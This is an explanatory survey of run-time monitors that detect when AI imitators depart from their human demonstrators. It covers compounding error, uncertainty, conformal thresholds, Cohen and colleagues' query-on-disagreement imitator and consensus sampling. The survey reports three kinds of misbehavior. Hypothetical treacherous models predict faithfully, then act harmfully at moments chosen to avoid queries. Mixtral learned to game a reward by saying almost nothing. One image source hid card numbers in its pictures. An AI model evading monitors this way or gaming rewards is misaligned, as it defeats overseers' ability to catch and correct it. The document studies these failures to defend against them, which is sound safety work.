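# Detecting at Run Time When an AI Imitator Has Left Its Human Demonstrators' Behavior

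## What it means for an imitator to leave its demonstrators' behavior

Imitation learning trains a model to act, using records of people acting. These people are its demonstrators, such as a driver, an operator guiding a robot arm, or the writers of a large body of text. The trained model is an imitator, and its job is to choose the actions its demonstrators would choose. Engineers use the method when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of grasping a wet cup. Few people could write down how firmly to grip it, though nearly anyone can demonstrate the grasp on camera.

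Behavior cloning, the simplest and still the dominant form of imitation learning, treats imitation as ordinary prediction. Engineers collect pairs of situations and the actions people took in them, then fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. Training usually minimizes the average of the loss −log π(a | x), where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy π gives to the recorded action a in situation x. For example, if a driver turned left and the policy gave that turn a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if the policy gave it one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The average covers only recorded situations, so in any other situation the policy's behavior depends on how the fitted model extrapolates.

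Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans in that position would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation, easy to tell from a real human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. Most of the paper rebuts six counterarguments, the majority of them about a subroutine that hijacks the imitator from inside. Cohen and Hutter do worry about agents that plan over the long term and that developers train to be as competent as possible. Whether or not the rebuttals succeed, the argument applies only while the imitator acts like a person, so people would want to know as soon as it stops.

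### How small errors compound

Driving is the standard example. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a modified Chevy van from about five minutes of a person's driving. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back from there. If the network steers slightly too far left when it drives, the van drifts, and the next camera image is a little unlike anything in training. The next steering choice is then likely to be a little worse, which moves the van further left.

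Pomerleau anticipated the problem and worked around it. His software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and paired each new image with a corrected steering direction. This worked because he knew the camera's position and could calculate the geometry, which few tasks allow.

The classical analysis of this drift, in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), bounds how much worse a cloned policy can do than its demonstrator. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Then its total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε, and on some tasks the excess grows with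 the square of T.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a short derivation of a bound on the imitator's expected loss. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, it never recovers and incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε or T, whichever is smaller. With ε at one in a thousand, the average worst-case loss is 4.9 steps in a run of 100 (four seconds at ALVINN's 25 images a second) and 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much, in a run of 200.

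Ross and colleagues offer an interactive remedy called DAgger. The imitator drives, the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action a person would have taken, and the engineer retrains on all the data gathered so far and repeats the process. The bound on the extra loss becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the error in situations the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the run's total loss if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a person could get the car back into its lane within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

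One experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space. More laps from the human expert did not improve the cloned driver, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

Later theory includes both more and less favorable results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain cloning with the log loss above can keep error growth linear in T. Their result requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, one policy shared across all steps, and a model class that contains the demonstrator's policy. For demonstrators who vary, they show that quadratic growth is unavoidable without some further condition, such as an ability to recover. Error can grow much faster when actions are continuous,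 such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in control systems that look benign, when expert and imitator are both simple policies. More complex policies or sufficiently spread-out demonstrations can reduce this problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the premise that changing the learning procedure will not remove the exponential growth, so engineers have to change the data they collect or have the policy commit to several actions at a time.

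These growth rates determine how much warning a monitor can give, and exponential growth leaves little time for one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, add that earlier formal work assumed a world that restarts after every run. That assumption fails for a driver who has only one car, and a low average error is of little use to that driver without a warning before the crash.

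### Novel inputs and deviating actions

Input novelty is how much the current input differs from the training inputs. Researchers call a very novel input out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether an input is OOD depends on the reference set, so snow is OOD for an imitator of Californian drivers but not for an imitator of Finnish ones. Action deviation is how much the imitator's action probabilities differ from the demonstrators' for the same input. Cohen and colleagues measure it by summing the absolute differences. If human drivers at a junction brake 70% of the time and swerve 30%, while the imitator brakes 40% and swerves 60%, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 2.

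In ALVINN, novel inputs and deviating actions did not always occur together. It could drive stretches of road that were absent from its training, in varied weather, so a novel input need not produce a deviating action. But Pomerleau also trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side, and when the van drove back the other way, it swerved from one edge of the road to the other. The network had learned only weak detectors for the road and was steering mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left. It swerved even though the dirt, road and ditch were all familiar and a human driver would hardly have noticed a difference.

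Strictly speaking, an imitator leaves its demonstrators' behavior when it acts differently than they would on the same input. Nobody can observe this while the system runs, because that would require knowing the demonstrators' probabilities for that exact input, and the demonstrators are not there. A person on call can give only one answer, which is a single sample from their own policy. If the imitator was about to go left and the person says right, both choices may be normal for the demonstrators.

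Detectors therefore use stand-ins. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that request help, lists those that earlier systems used to decide when to call a human: a prediction of the action error, disagreement among several models trained on the same demonstrations, novelty of the state, and a learned estimate of risk. Other detectors sample the imitator's own actions repeatedly and measure the spread, or fit a small classifier to the network's internal activations. All of these can be computed without a human present, but any of them can diverge from the quantity of interest. For instance, several models trained on the same van's recordings could all learn to steer by the ditch and still agree with one another while steering into it.

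### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Spread is an especially unreliable proxy because it has two sources. Suppose a fallen branch blocks the middle of a lane, and half of the recorded drivers pass it on the left and half on the right. A perfect imitator would give each side a probability of 50%, and more recordings would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data there is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more demonstrations would reduce it. It would arise, for example, if the recordings included only one drive past the branch in fog.

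Suppose four networks are trained on these drives. At the branch in clear weather, each network gives left 50% and right 50%. In the fog, two give left 100% and two give right 100%. The average is an even split in both cases, so only a comparison between the networks can distinguish real variation in what human drivers do from uncertainty about what they would do. A monitor that raises an alarm based on the spread of the averaged output will stop the car at every branch where people are free to go either way.

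Low spread can be just as misleading. A model that outputs a single steering angle and is trained to minimize squared error will learn the average of left and right, so it will steer straight into the branch every time, with no spread. Gao and colleagues describe the same fault in robots that learn to pick up a cup from people who sometimes take the handle and sometimes the rim, since the average of two good grasps may not work. Many current robot policies avoid this by sampling actions from a learned distribution. However, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), sampled actions can vary greatly from one timestep to the next, which makes failures harder to detect.

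### Unfamiliar input, non-human action, failed task

Work on run-time monitoring tries to detect at least three different events: an unfamiliar input, an action the demonstrators would not take, and failure at the task. Papers easily shift from one to another. The differences matter because an imitator can fail exactly as its demonstrators would. If they fumble an awkward peg one time in ten, a perfect imitator will too, with zero action deviation. An imitator can also succeed in a way its demonstrators would not, as when a robot throws a plate into the rack or a car arrives on time by driving on the sidewalk.

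There is a reasonable case for merging the three. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observe that the training data for a robot imitator naturally consist of successful runs, which makes a failed run OOD by construction. If every recorded demonstration ends with the peg in place, a dropped peg is both a failure and something absent from the records. This argument holds reasonably well after the drop but is less convincing for the moments before it, when an alarm would be most useful. Zhang and colleagues argue against using novelty as the target at all. A capable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene on its own, so a takeover would only disrupt it, while runs in familiar setups frequently fail because an object slips, something blocks the camera or control errors build up. Sound and faulty actions both occur with familiar and novel inputs alike,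 so some detectors, such as FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combine a check on the input with a check on the action.

Most robot studies label task failure. Xu and colleagues mark each rollout (one complete run of the policy on a task) as 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded, and Zhang and colleagues also label strictly by outcome. Studies do this because anyone can check whether a towel ended up folded, but nobody has a good way to check whether a person would have moved the arm like that. As a result, published accuracy figures for robots mostly measure how well a monitor detects task failure, rather than how well it detects departures from the demonstrators' behavior. If a robot flings a plate but still completes the task, a monitor that flags it is counted as raising a false alarm.

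### Scoring an alarm

Two rates describe how well an alarm works, and both depend on which target the labels represent. Recall is the share of cases the detector flags among those it should flag. The false-alarm rate is the share it flags among acceptable cases. Robotics papers often report the true negative rate (one minus the false-alarm rate) and average it with recall to get balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

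By this measure, novelty predicts failure only weakly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests five novelty scores on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements). The robot succeeded in 40.3% of rollouts. On tasks of a kind already seen, the five scores reached balanced accuracies between 0.535 and 0.642. On unseen tasks they ranged from 0.551 to 0.704, and the score that did best had done worst on seen tasks. Results were better in a separate test on a physical robot, where one of the same scores reached 0.779 on seen kitchen tasks. Novelty therefore gives some information about failure, but how much is hard to predict from one setting to the next.

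How often an alarm is correct depends on how common failures are, as well as on the detector's recall and false-alarm rate. In 1,000 rollouts of which 100 fail, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 80 failures and 90 successes, so slightly under half of its alarms are correct. If only 10 rollouts fail, it flags 8 failures and 99 successes. An operator who responds to these alarms will find nothing wrong more than nine times in ten, and will probably stop responding.

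### Setting the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide what score is too high. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set that threshold so that it bounds a chosen error rate. In the basic form, called split conformal, the engineer sets aside a calibration set of acceptable cases not used in training and computes the detector's score on each.

Suppose an engineer has 49 calibration scores, where higher means more suspicious, and will tolerate false alarms on 10% of acceptable cases. To set the threshold, the engineer adds one to the number of scores, multiplies by 0.9, and rounds up if necessary. This gives 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the threshold is the 45th smallest score. Any score above it triggers the alarm.

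If nothing distinguishes a new acceptable case from the 49 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking (leaving ties aside). It exceeds the threshold, the 45th old score, only if it lands in places 46 to 50, which has a probability of 5 in 50, or 10%. Using the 44th score (90% of 49, rounded) would raise that probability to 12%. For a 1% target, the engineer needs at least 99 scores, so 49 are too few to set any threshold.

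The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 49 scores, the true rate for any one set varies around that average with a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

When engineers calibrate on successful runs, as Xu and colleagues do with a version whose threshold changes during a run, this guarantee limits how often the detector wrongly flags a success as a failure. It does not cover recall, the share of failures the detector catches. A detector that assigned scores at random, ignoring the robot, would satisfy the 10% bound and catch about 10% of failures.

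The counting also assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of all the cases is equally probable. Successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable, since a car that is drifting now will probably still be drifting at the next step. One solution is to give each rollout a single score, such as the highest it reaches, and calibrate on whole rollouts. A change of conditions is harder to handle, and such changes are often the reason people want a monitor. If the calibration drives all took place on dry roads, sound driving in snow may score above the threshold far more than 10% of the time.

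## A Bayesian imitator that asks when its models disagree

A conformal threshold is reliable only while new cases resemble the calibration set. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that does not need this resemblance, for an environment that never resets. It keeps a list of candidate models of its human demonstrator and acts when the plausible ones predict the same action. The more their predictions differ, the more likely it is to hand the decision to the human. The design is theoretical, and nobody knows how to run it outside toy problems. It is useful mainly because it shows the conditions under which a monitor could measure action deviation directly rather than through a proxy.

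### From candidate models to an action

Each model on the list is a complete policy that the demonstrator might be following. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time. Each model π starts with a prior weight w(π), and the weights sum to 1. If the models are programs, the weight can halve for each extra bit of length, so that simpler programs start with more weight.

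Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The posterior weight w(π | h) of model π is therefore proportional to w(π) × ∏ π(a | h'), where w(π) is the prior weight, h is the history so far, and the product runs over the demonstrator's actions a, each with the history h' that preceded it. If one model gave an action probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the ratio of the first model's weight to the second's triples. The imitator's own actions do not enter the product, because they are not evidence about the demonstrator.

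The imitator then uses a number α between 0 and 1 to choose which models to consider. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. Suppose four models have weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α at 0.1, the threshold for the third model is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, so only the top two stay. With α at 0.05, the third model's threshold is 0.049, so it stays, while the fourth's is 0.05, so it drops out. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator never keeps more than 1/α models.

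The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. Suppose there are two actions and two models in the set, one with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other with (0.6, 0.4). The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it queries the demonstrator, who then picks the action, and that choice becomes new evidence about the models.

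An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models instead. With equal weights, it would act with probabilities (0.75, 0.25) and never ask. Under the minimum rule, if any model in the set gives an action a low probability, the imitator does too, however many other models favor it.

Randomness in the demonstrator does not trigger queries. If every model in the set gives left 50% and right 50% at the fallen branch, the minima are 0.5 and 0.5, no probability is left for a query, and the car picks a side without asking. If half the models give left 100% and the other half give right 100%, as the networks did in the fog, both minima are zero and the imitator always asks. The rule therefore responds to epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. A strange input leads to a query only if the models disagree about what to do there. Some other learners with guarantees instead decide whether to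 ask by the distance between the new input and earlier ones.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by sending a booking team yes-or-no answers about four desired features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and food that looks good on Instagram. For each client and feature, she answers yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That allows 3¹² = 531,441 possible employees, and the imitator's list contains all of them.

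A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star will quit after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator queried the employee 487 ± 53 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients make requests in three steps out of eight on average, so the employee handled about 4% of requests.

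The star-loving client stays because of the minimum rule. As long as the employee has never recommended that client a restaurant without a star, the model in which she always asks for a star remains in the set. That model gives "no star" a probability of zero, so the imitator cannot choose that option without her.

The paper also shows a snapshot of one run at step 1,000. For one recommendation to the second client, the leading model's probability was 0.222, but the imitator used 0.111 because a model still in the set gave that figure. That model's weight could be as little as about one four-millionth of the leader's. The imitator can be this cautious here because there are only a few ways to be wrong and the true employee is among the candidate models.

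### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems all assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list. Its prior weight is w*, and θ is the probability of a query at a given step.

By Theorem 1, the expected sum of θ³, the cube of the query probability, over an infinite run is at most A(24/w* + 12)/α³, where A is the number of possible actions. Because this sum is finite, queries become rare, but they need not stop. For instance, a query probability of 1/√t at step t is compatible with the theorem and would produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it asks. For a predictor that sees the right answer at every step, the sum of squared disagreements is bounded. The imitator sees an answer only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ.

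The theorem's constant is so large that, if all 531,441 employees have equal prior weight, the bound for the travel agency is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of 32,768 cubed probabilities can never exceed 32,768, so the theorem adds no constraint on a run of that length. The low query count in the toy example is therefore an empirical result that the theorem does not guarantee.

By Theorem 2, the true model stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w*, where w* is its prior weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a later paper that reuses this result, gives a short argument for it. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior weight is at most δ. A model with weight of at least α is always in the set, because the combined weight in the rule never exceeds 1. The true model can therefore drop out only if its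 weight falls below α, which is a fraction α/w* of its prior weight. If w* is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance of that is at most one in a thousand.

By Theorem 3, if the true policy stays in the set, the expected sum of the cubed action deviations over an infinite run is finite, so the imitator's deviation from the demonstrator shrinks toward zero. The deviation counts only the probabilities with which the imitator acts unaided. At each step it equals θ, because every minimum is at or below the true probability and the shortfalls add up to the leftover probability, θ. The imitator can therefore compute its own action deviation at run time, provided the true policy is in the set.

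Theorems 4 and 5 concern whole histories and need one more condition, called fairness, which requires that an action have the same effects whoever chose it. A client who leaves on learning that software picked the restaurant would break this condition. Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence between the histories that the imitator produces and those the demonstrator would have produced. This divergence measures how much evidence an observer could expect to gather that the imitator, and not the demonstrator, was acting. Over t steps, the bound grows with t²ᐟ³, so the evidence per step goes to zero.

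### Why unlikely events stay unlikely

The main result, Theorem 5, covers events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. It gives an upper bound on the probability of such an event with the imitator acting, and this bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero.

The proof starts from the minimum rule. While the true policy is in the set, the imitator's unaided probability for any action is at most p, the demonstrator's probability for that action. Queries add at most θ × p, since the demonstrator answers them, so the total is at most (1 + θ)p. Suppose the true policy in the two-model example is (0.6, 0.4). The first action then has a total probability of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, which is exactly 1.3 times 0.6. The second has 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22, well below 0.4. The bound also means that an action the demonstrator would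 never take has probability zero.

These factors multiply over a run. Ten steps with θ at 0.3 could make a given history at most 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as likely as under the demonstrator. If the models then agree and θ is near zero, the product barely grows.

Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, and a rare event may occur in exactly the histories where the imitator asks far more than usual. The final bound allows for this and is much weaker as a result. For very unlikely events, it shrinks roughly as one over the cube of log(1/q), where q is the demonstrator's probability of the event. Going from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in 10²⁰⁰ would reduce it by a factor of only eight. In the travel agency, with equal priors, the bound would fall below 1 only for events with q under about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorem also does not apply if the true policy drops out of the set, which has a probability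 of up to α/w*.

So nobody could use Theorem 5 to certify a real system. It is interesting because it shows that such a bound exists for a learner that starts out ignorant, in a world without restarts and with no limit on how bad an outcome can be. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that losses were limited.

### What the guarantees assume

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. The list must contain the true demonstrator, and someone must choose a good α. They concede that the first condition often can't be met, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They suggest that a close approximation on the list might be good enough, but they don't prove anything about that case.

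The imitator can go wrong when no model on its list matches the demonstrator. Suppose the travel agency employee wants vegetarian options for one client half the time, but the two remaining models put the probability at 1/3 and 2/3. Each answer she gives doubles the weight of one model relative to the other, so their relative weight follows a random walk. While both are in the set, the imitator asks about a third of the time. After some 2,200 answers on average, one model is ahead by a factor of 2⁴⁷ and the other drops out. If the other features are settled by then, the imitator stops asking and uses the wrong probability permanently. Its computed θ is then zero, even though it still deviates from the employee's behavior. The van that steered by the ditch would be a more dangerous case of the same failure if every model on its list relied on the ditch.

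The authors recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w*, but nobody knows w*, and they offer no general way to estimate it. Guessing too low weakens the bound on querying, which becomes a thousand times larger when α is reduced tenfold. If w* itself is ten times smaller and α is reduced by the same factor, the bound grows about ten thousandfold.

One remedy is to have the demonstrator act alone for the first N steps and use the resulting weights as the new prior. If each step halves the rivals' total weight relative to the true model's, 20 steps raise the true model's weight from one in a million to about one half, and 30 steps raise it to about 99.9%. The early steps barely help if each rival differs from the true model at only one step, and that step is different for each rival.

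Setting α too high is dangerous. Koen Holtman described such a case in the comments on michaelcohen (2021), *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post in which Cohen announced the result. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ models with equal weight. All but one match the true model's predictions until the demonstrator is distracted, and then predict an action that kills the demonstrator. With α at 10⁻⁴, the set holds only 10⁴ of the tied models, so the true one is almost certainly missing and the imitator takes that action without asking. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the set includes every model. The true one gives the killing a probability of zero, so the imitator asks.

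The design also requires a demonstrator who can answer at any moment and in time. Waiting for a reply is feasible when recommending a restaurant but not when driving a car at speed. Even rare queries are a burden in long tasks. If an imitator of a writer had a 1% chance of asking for help at each word, it would need help with more than 99% of 500-word answers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in the same comments whether waiting would be safe if many such systems stopped at once.

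### The dispute over the number of queries

Cohen wrote the post in February 2021 for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The problem in its title is that a search for a model that predicts well may select one with goals of its own. Such a model, which commenters called treacherous, could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years, then predict a harmful action when taking that action would serve its goals. The minimum rule stops treacherous models as long as the true model is in the set, because the true model would disagree with the harmful prediction and the imitator would ask the demonstrator instead of acting.

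Christiano doubted that the number of queries would be practical. In the exchange under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he imagined an imitator with N models of a demonstrator who never acts randomly. One model is correct, and the imitator faces N decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one wrong model disagrees with the correct prediction and the rest agree with it. The imitator therefore sees one model disagree with all the others every time and can't tell when that model is right, so it has to ask N times. If the models have equal prior weights, N is 1/w*, where w* is the prior weight of the correct model. For a realistic model of a human, w* would be astronomically small.

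Cohen agreed that the number of queries could be that high, and added that the bound in the paper was worse. But he thought the example had little to do with the real world. If the imitator first observes a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more weight than the correct one will probably have predicted something else. At that rate, each observation rules out half of those models, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w*. Once the remaining models can all predict well, the number of further queries depends on the weight of treacherous models relative to the correct one, and he considered a number proportional to that ratio acceptable.

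Christiano would not be surprised if the honest version of a model needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one, when the model takes a trillion bits to write down. The treacherous version's prior probability would then be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times the honest version's. Cohen expected the honest version to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate and run a longer one, and the longer one might be a simulation of a human.

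They also disagreed about when treacherous models would act. Cohen expected many of them to pick the same few important moments, so that one query would expose them all. Christiano thought competent ones would avoid moments when a query was likely. He argued that with two billion such models and a budget of a billion queries, some of the two billion best opportunities must have at most an even chance of a query. Cohen replied that the imitator decides whether to query after the models have made their predictions, so a model that departs from the others on its own always triggers a query. Using up the human's time this way would help other treacherous models, but not the one that triggered the query.

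Christiano was right that the paper doesn't prove the number of queries is small enough to be practical, and Cohen acknowledged this. Cohen's case for optimism depends on what the rival models are like, and he doubted that he could express it mathematically without simply assuming it. Cohen and Hutter later argued against the danger of treacherous models, a concern they trace to a 2016 argument by Christiano.

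Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the thread, sketched a rule that needs fewer queries when demonstrators choose between two actions and never act randomly. Suppose harmful models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. The imitator takes an action if the models predicting it outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or if no surviving model predicts the other. Otherwise it asks. At first, each query eliminates about half of the surviving weight. Later, each query eliminates at least one model, with a weight of at least δ. The total number of queries is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ, or about a hundred if ε is 1% and δ is 0.01%. Christiano accepted the count for this case but gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, so he and Kosoy were back to their original disagreement.

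Other commenters objected that nobody trains neural networks this way. Evan Hubinger compared ordinary training to finding the single most probable model, whereas Cohen's method needs many. Several separately trained networks could replace the list of models, but another commenter warned that they might share the same errors. Cohen agreed, and said he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

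### Attempts to make it practical

Three years later, the theory had still not been implemented. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wanted to use the imitator to restrain other systems. Developers of language models often train a model to earn a reward while penalizing it for moving too far from a base model that imitates human text. The paper shows that this penalty can fail when the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator. In novel situations, such an imitator cannot rule out actions that the demonstrator would never take, so it gives them some probability, and a system trained to earn reward can make them more likely.

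They demonstrated part of this with the language model Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher who was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the model learned to say almost nothing, so the student said nothing. The penalty for this was at most 10 nats over the whole conversation, roughly what it would be if one in 22,000 training conversations went that way. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers responds to a student with repeated silence.

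Using the minimum rule as the base solves the problem in theory. As long as the true policy is in the set of plausible models, the rule's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so any system that stays close to the base is at least as close to the demonstrator. The experiment did not test this remedy, because how to approximate the rule with a feasible amount of computation is an open question. The authors think an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* also uses a set of plausible models, but to estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm. If the true theory is in the set, the highest estimate is an upper bound on the true probability.

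*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) comes closest to a working version. Its method needs only a handful of existing models that can report the probability of any output. The user states how many of them, s, are safe, without having to know which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average over all the models. If it rejects the output, it draws again, and after R rejections it abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1 this is the minimum rule, so the two models from the earlier example would again give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a 0.3 chance of abstaining.

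Consensus sampling guarantees that an unsafe output is at most R times as likely as it is, on average, under the s safest models. The guarantee requires enough safe models on the list instead of a true one. The test used three sources of images, one of which hid a fictitious card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned no such images in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R at 1 and on none with R at 4. The test was easy because the source that hid the numbers gave its own images a probability of one, which made them stand out.

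The main obstacle is that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because they can give the same good answer in different words. The probability they share may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when the possible answers are tightly constrained, as in yes-or-no decisions. An imitator that only chooses whether to brake is therefore a better candidate for the method than one that writes essays.

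## Learners that ask a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

Cohen and colleagues' imitator must track every plausible model of its demonstrator, which takes an impractical amount of computation for any realistic list of models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses distance instead. When the current input is too far from inputs a human mentor has already dealt with, the learner asks the mentor what to do. It copies the mentor's answers and gets no other feedback, so it is in effect an imitator with the mentor as its demonstrator. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the method and extends it to worlds where the learner's actions affect what it faces later.

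### Multiplying the payoffs

At each step, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe (irreparable harm), given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, of which 999 are safe and one has an even chance of ending in a fatal crash. The average payoff is 0.9995, but the product of the payoffs is 0.5. In a run of a million steps with one such gamble, the average rises to 0.9999995 and the product is still 0.5. Most learning theory uses sums or averages, which let a learner make up for a mistake by doing well later, but a learner can't do that after a fatal crash. Small repeated risks also lower the product, which falls to 0.37 if the payoff is 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps.

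Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. If the mentor would finish safely with probability 0.99 and the learner with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as runs get longer. The mentor can be imperfect, but then the learner is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

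### When to ask

An ordinary learning algorithm runs in the background and proposes an action. The learner then finds the earlier query closest to the current input among those where the mentor took that action. If the distance is at most a threshold ε, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.

For example, suppose the input is the gap to the car ahead and ε is 3 meters. The mentor has braked at a gap of 10 meters and kept going at 30. Now the gap is 12 meters. If the algorithm proposes braking, the learner brakes, because the nearest query with that answer is only 2 meters away. If the algorithm proposes to keep going, the nearest query with that answer is 18 meters away, so the learner asks the mentor. The rule therefore depends on the proposed action as well as on how new the input is.

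The background algorithm keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies and samples from these policies. It queries the mentor at random moments, whatever the input, and reduces the weight of the policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. These random queries keep the number of errors small, and the distance check limits the harm each error can do.

The limit on harm assumes that what the mentor does at one input is nearly as safe at nearby inputs, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Formally, |μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x'))| ≤ L‖x − x'‖, where μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a at input x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and L is a constant. If L is 0.01 per meter, copying an action that the mentor took within 3 meters adds at most 0.03 to the chance of a crash. Five such actions add at most 0.15.

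The mentor may still act differently at nearby inputs, so the learner may deviate from the mentor's actions without asking. The guarantee therefore limits the harm from these deviations, whereas Cohen and colleagues bound the deviation itself.

### Regret and the rate of queries

Let T be the number of steps and n the number of dimensions of the input. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner then errs on at most about T^(1/(2n+2)) steps. Multiplying by ε gives a total regret of about T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows. The number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T. With one dimension and 100 million steps, these formulas give about 100 errors, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total regret of about 0.01. The learner asks the mentor about a million times, or on 1% of steps.

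These figures get much worse with more dimensions. With ten, the same formula gives queries on 43% of the 100 million steps, and the rate would not fall to 1% until the run reached 10⁴⁴ steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. The paper acknowledges that its bounds barely improve on asking at every step when there are many dimensions, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. According to the paper, an initial set of demonstrations should help a great deal, because the learner starts with nothing and has to ask questions across the whole space.

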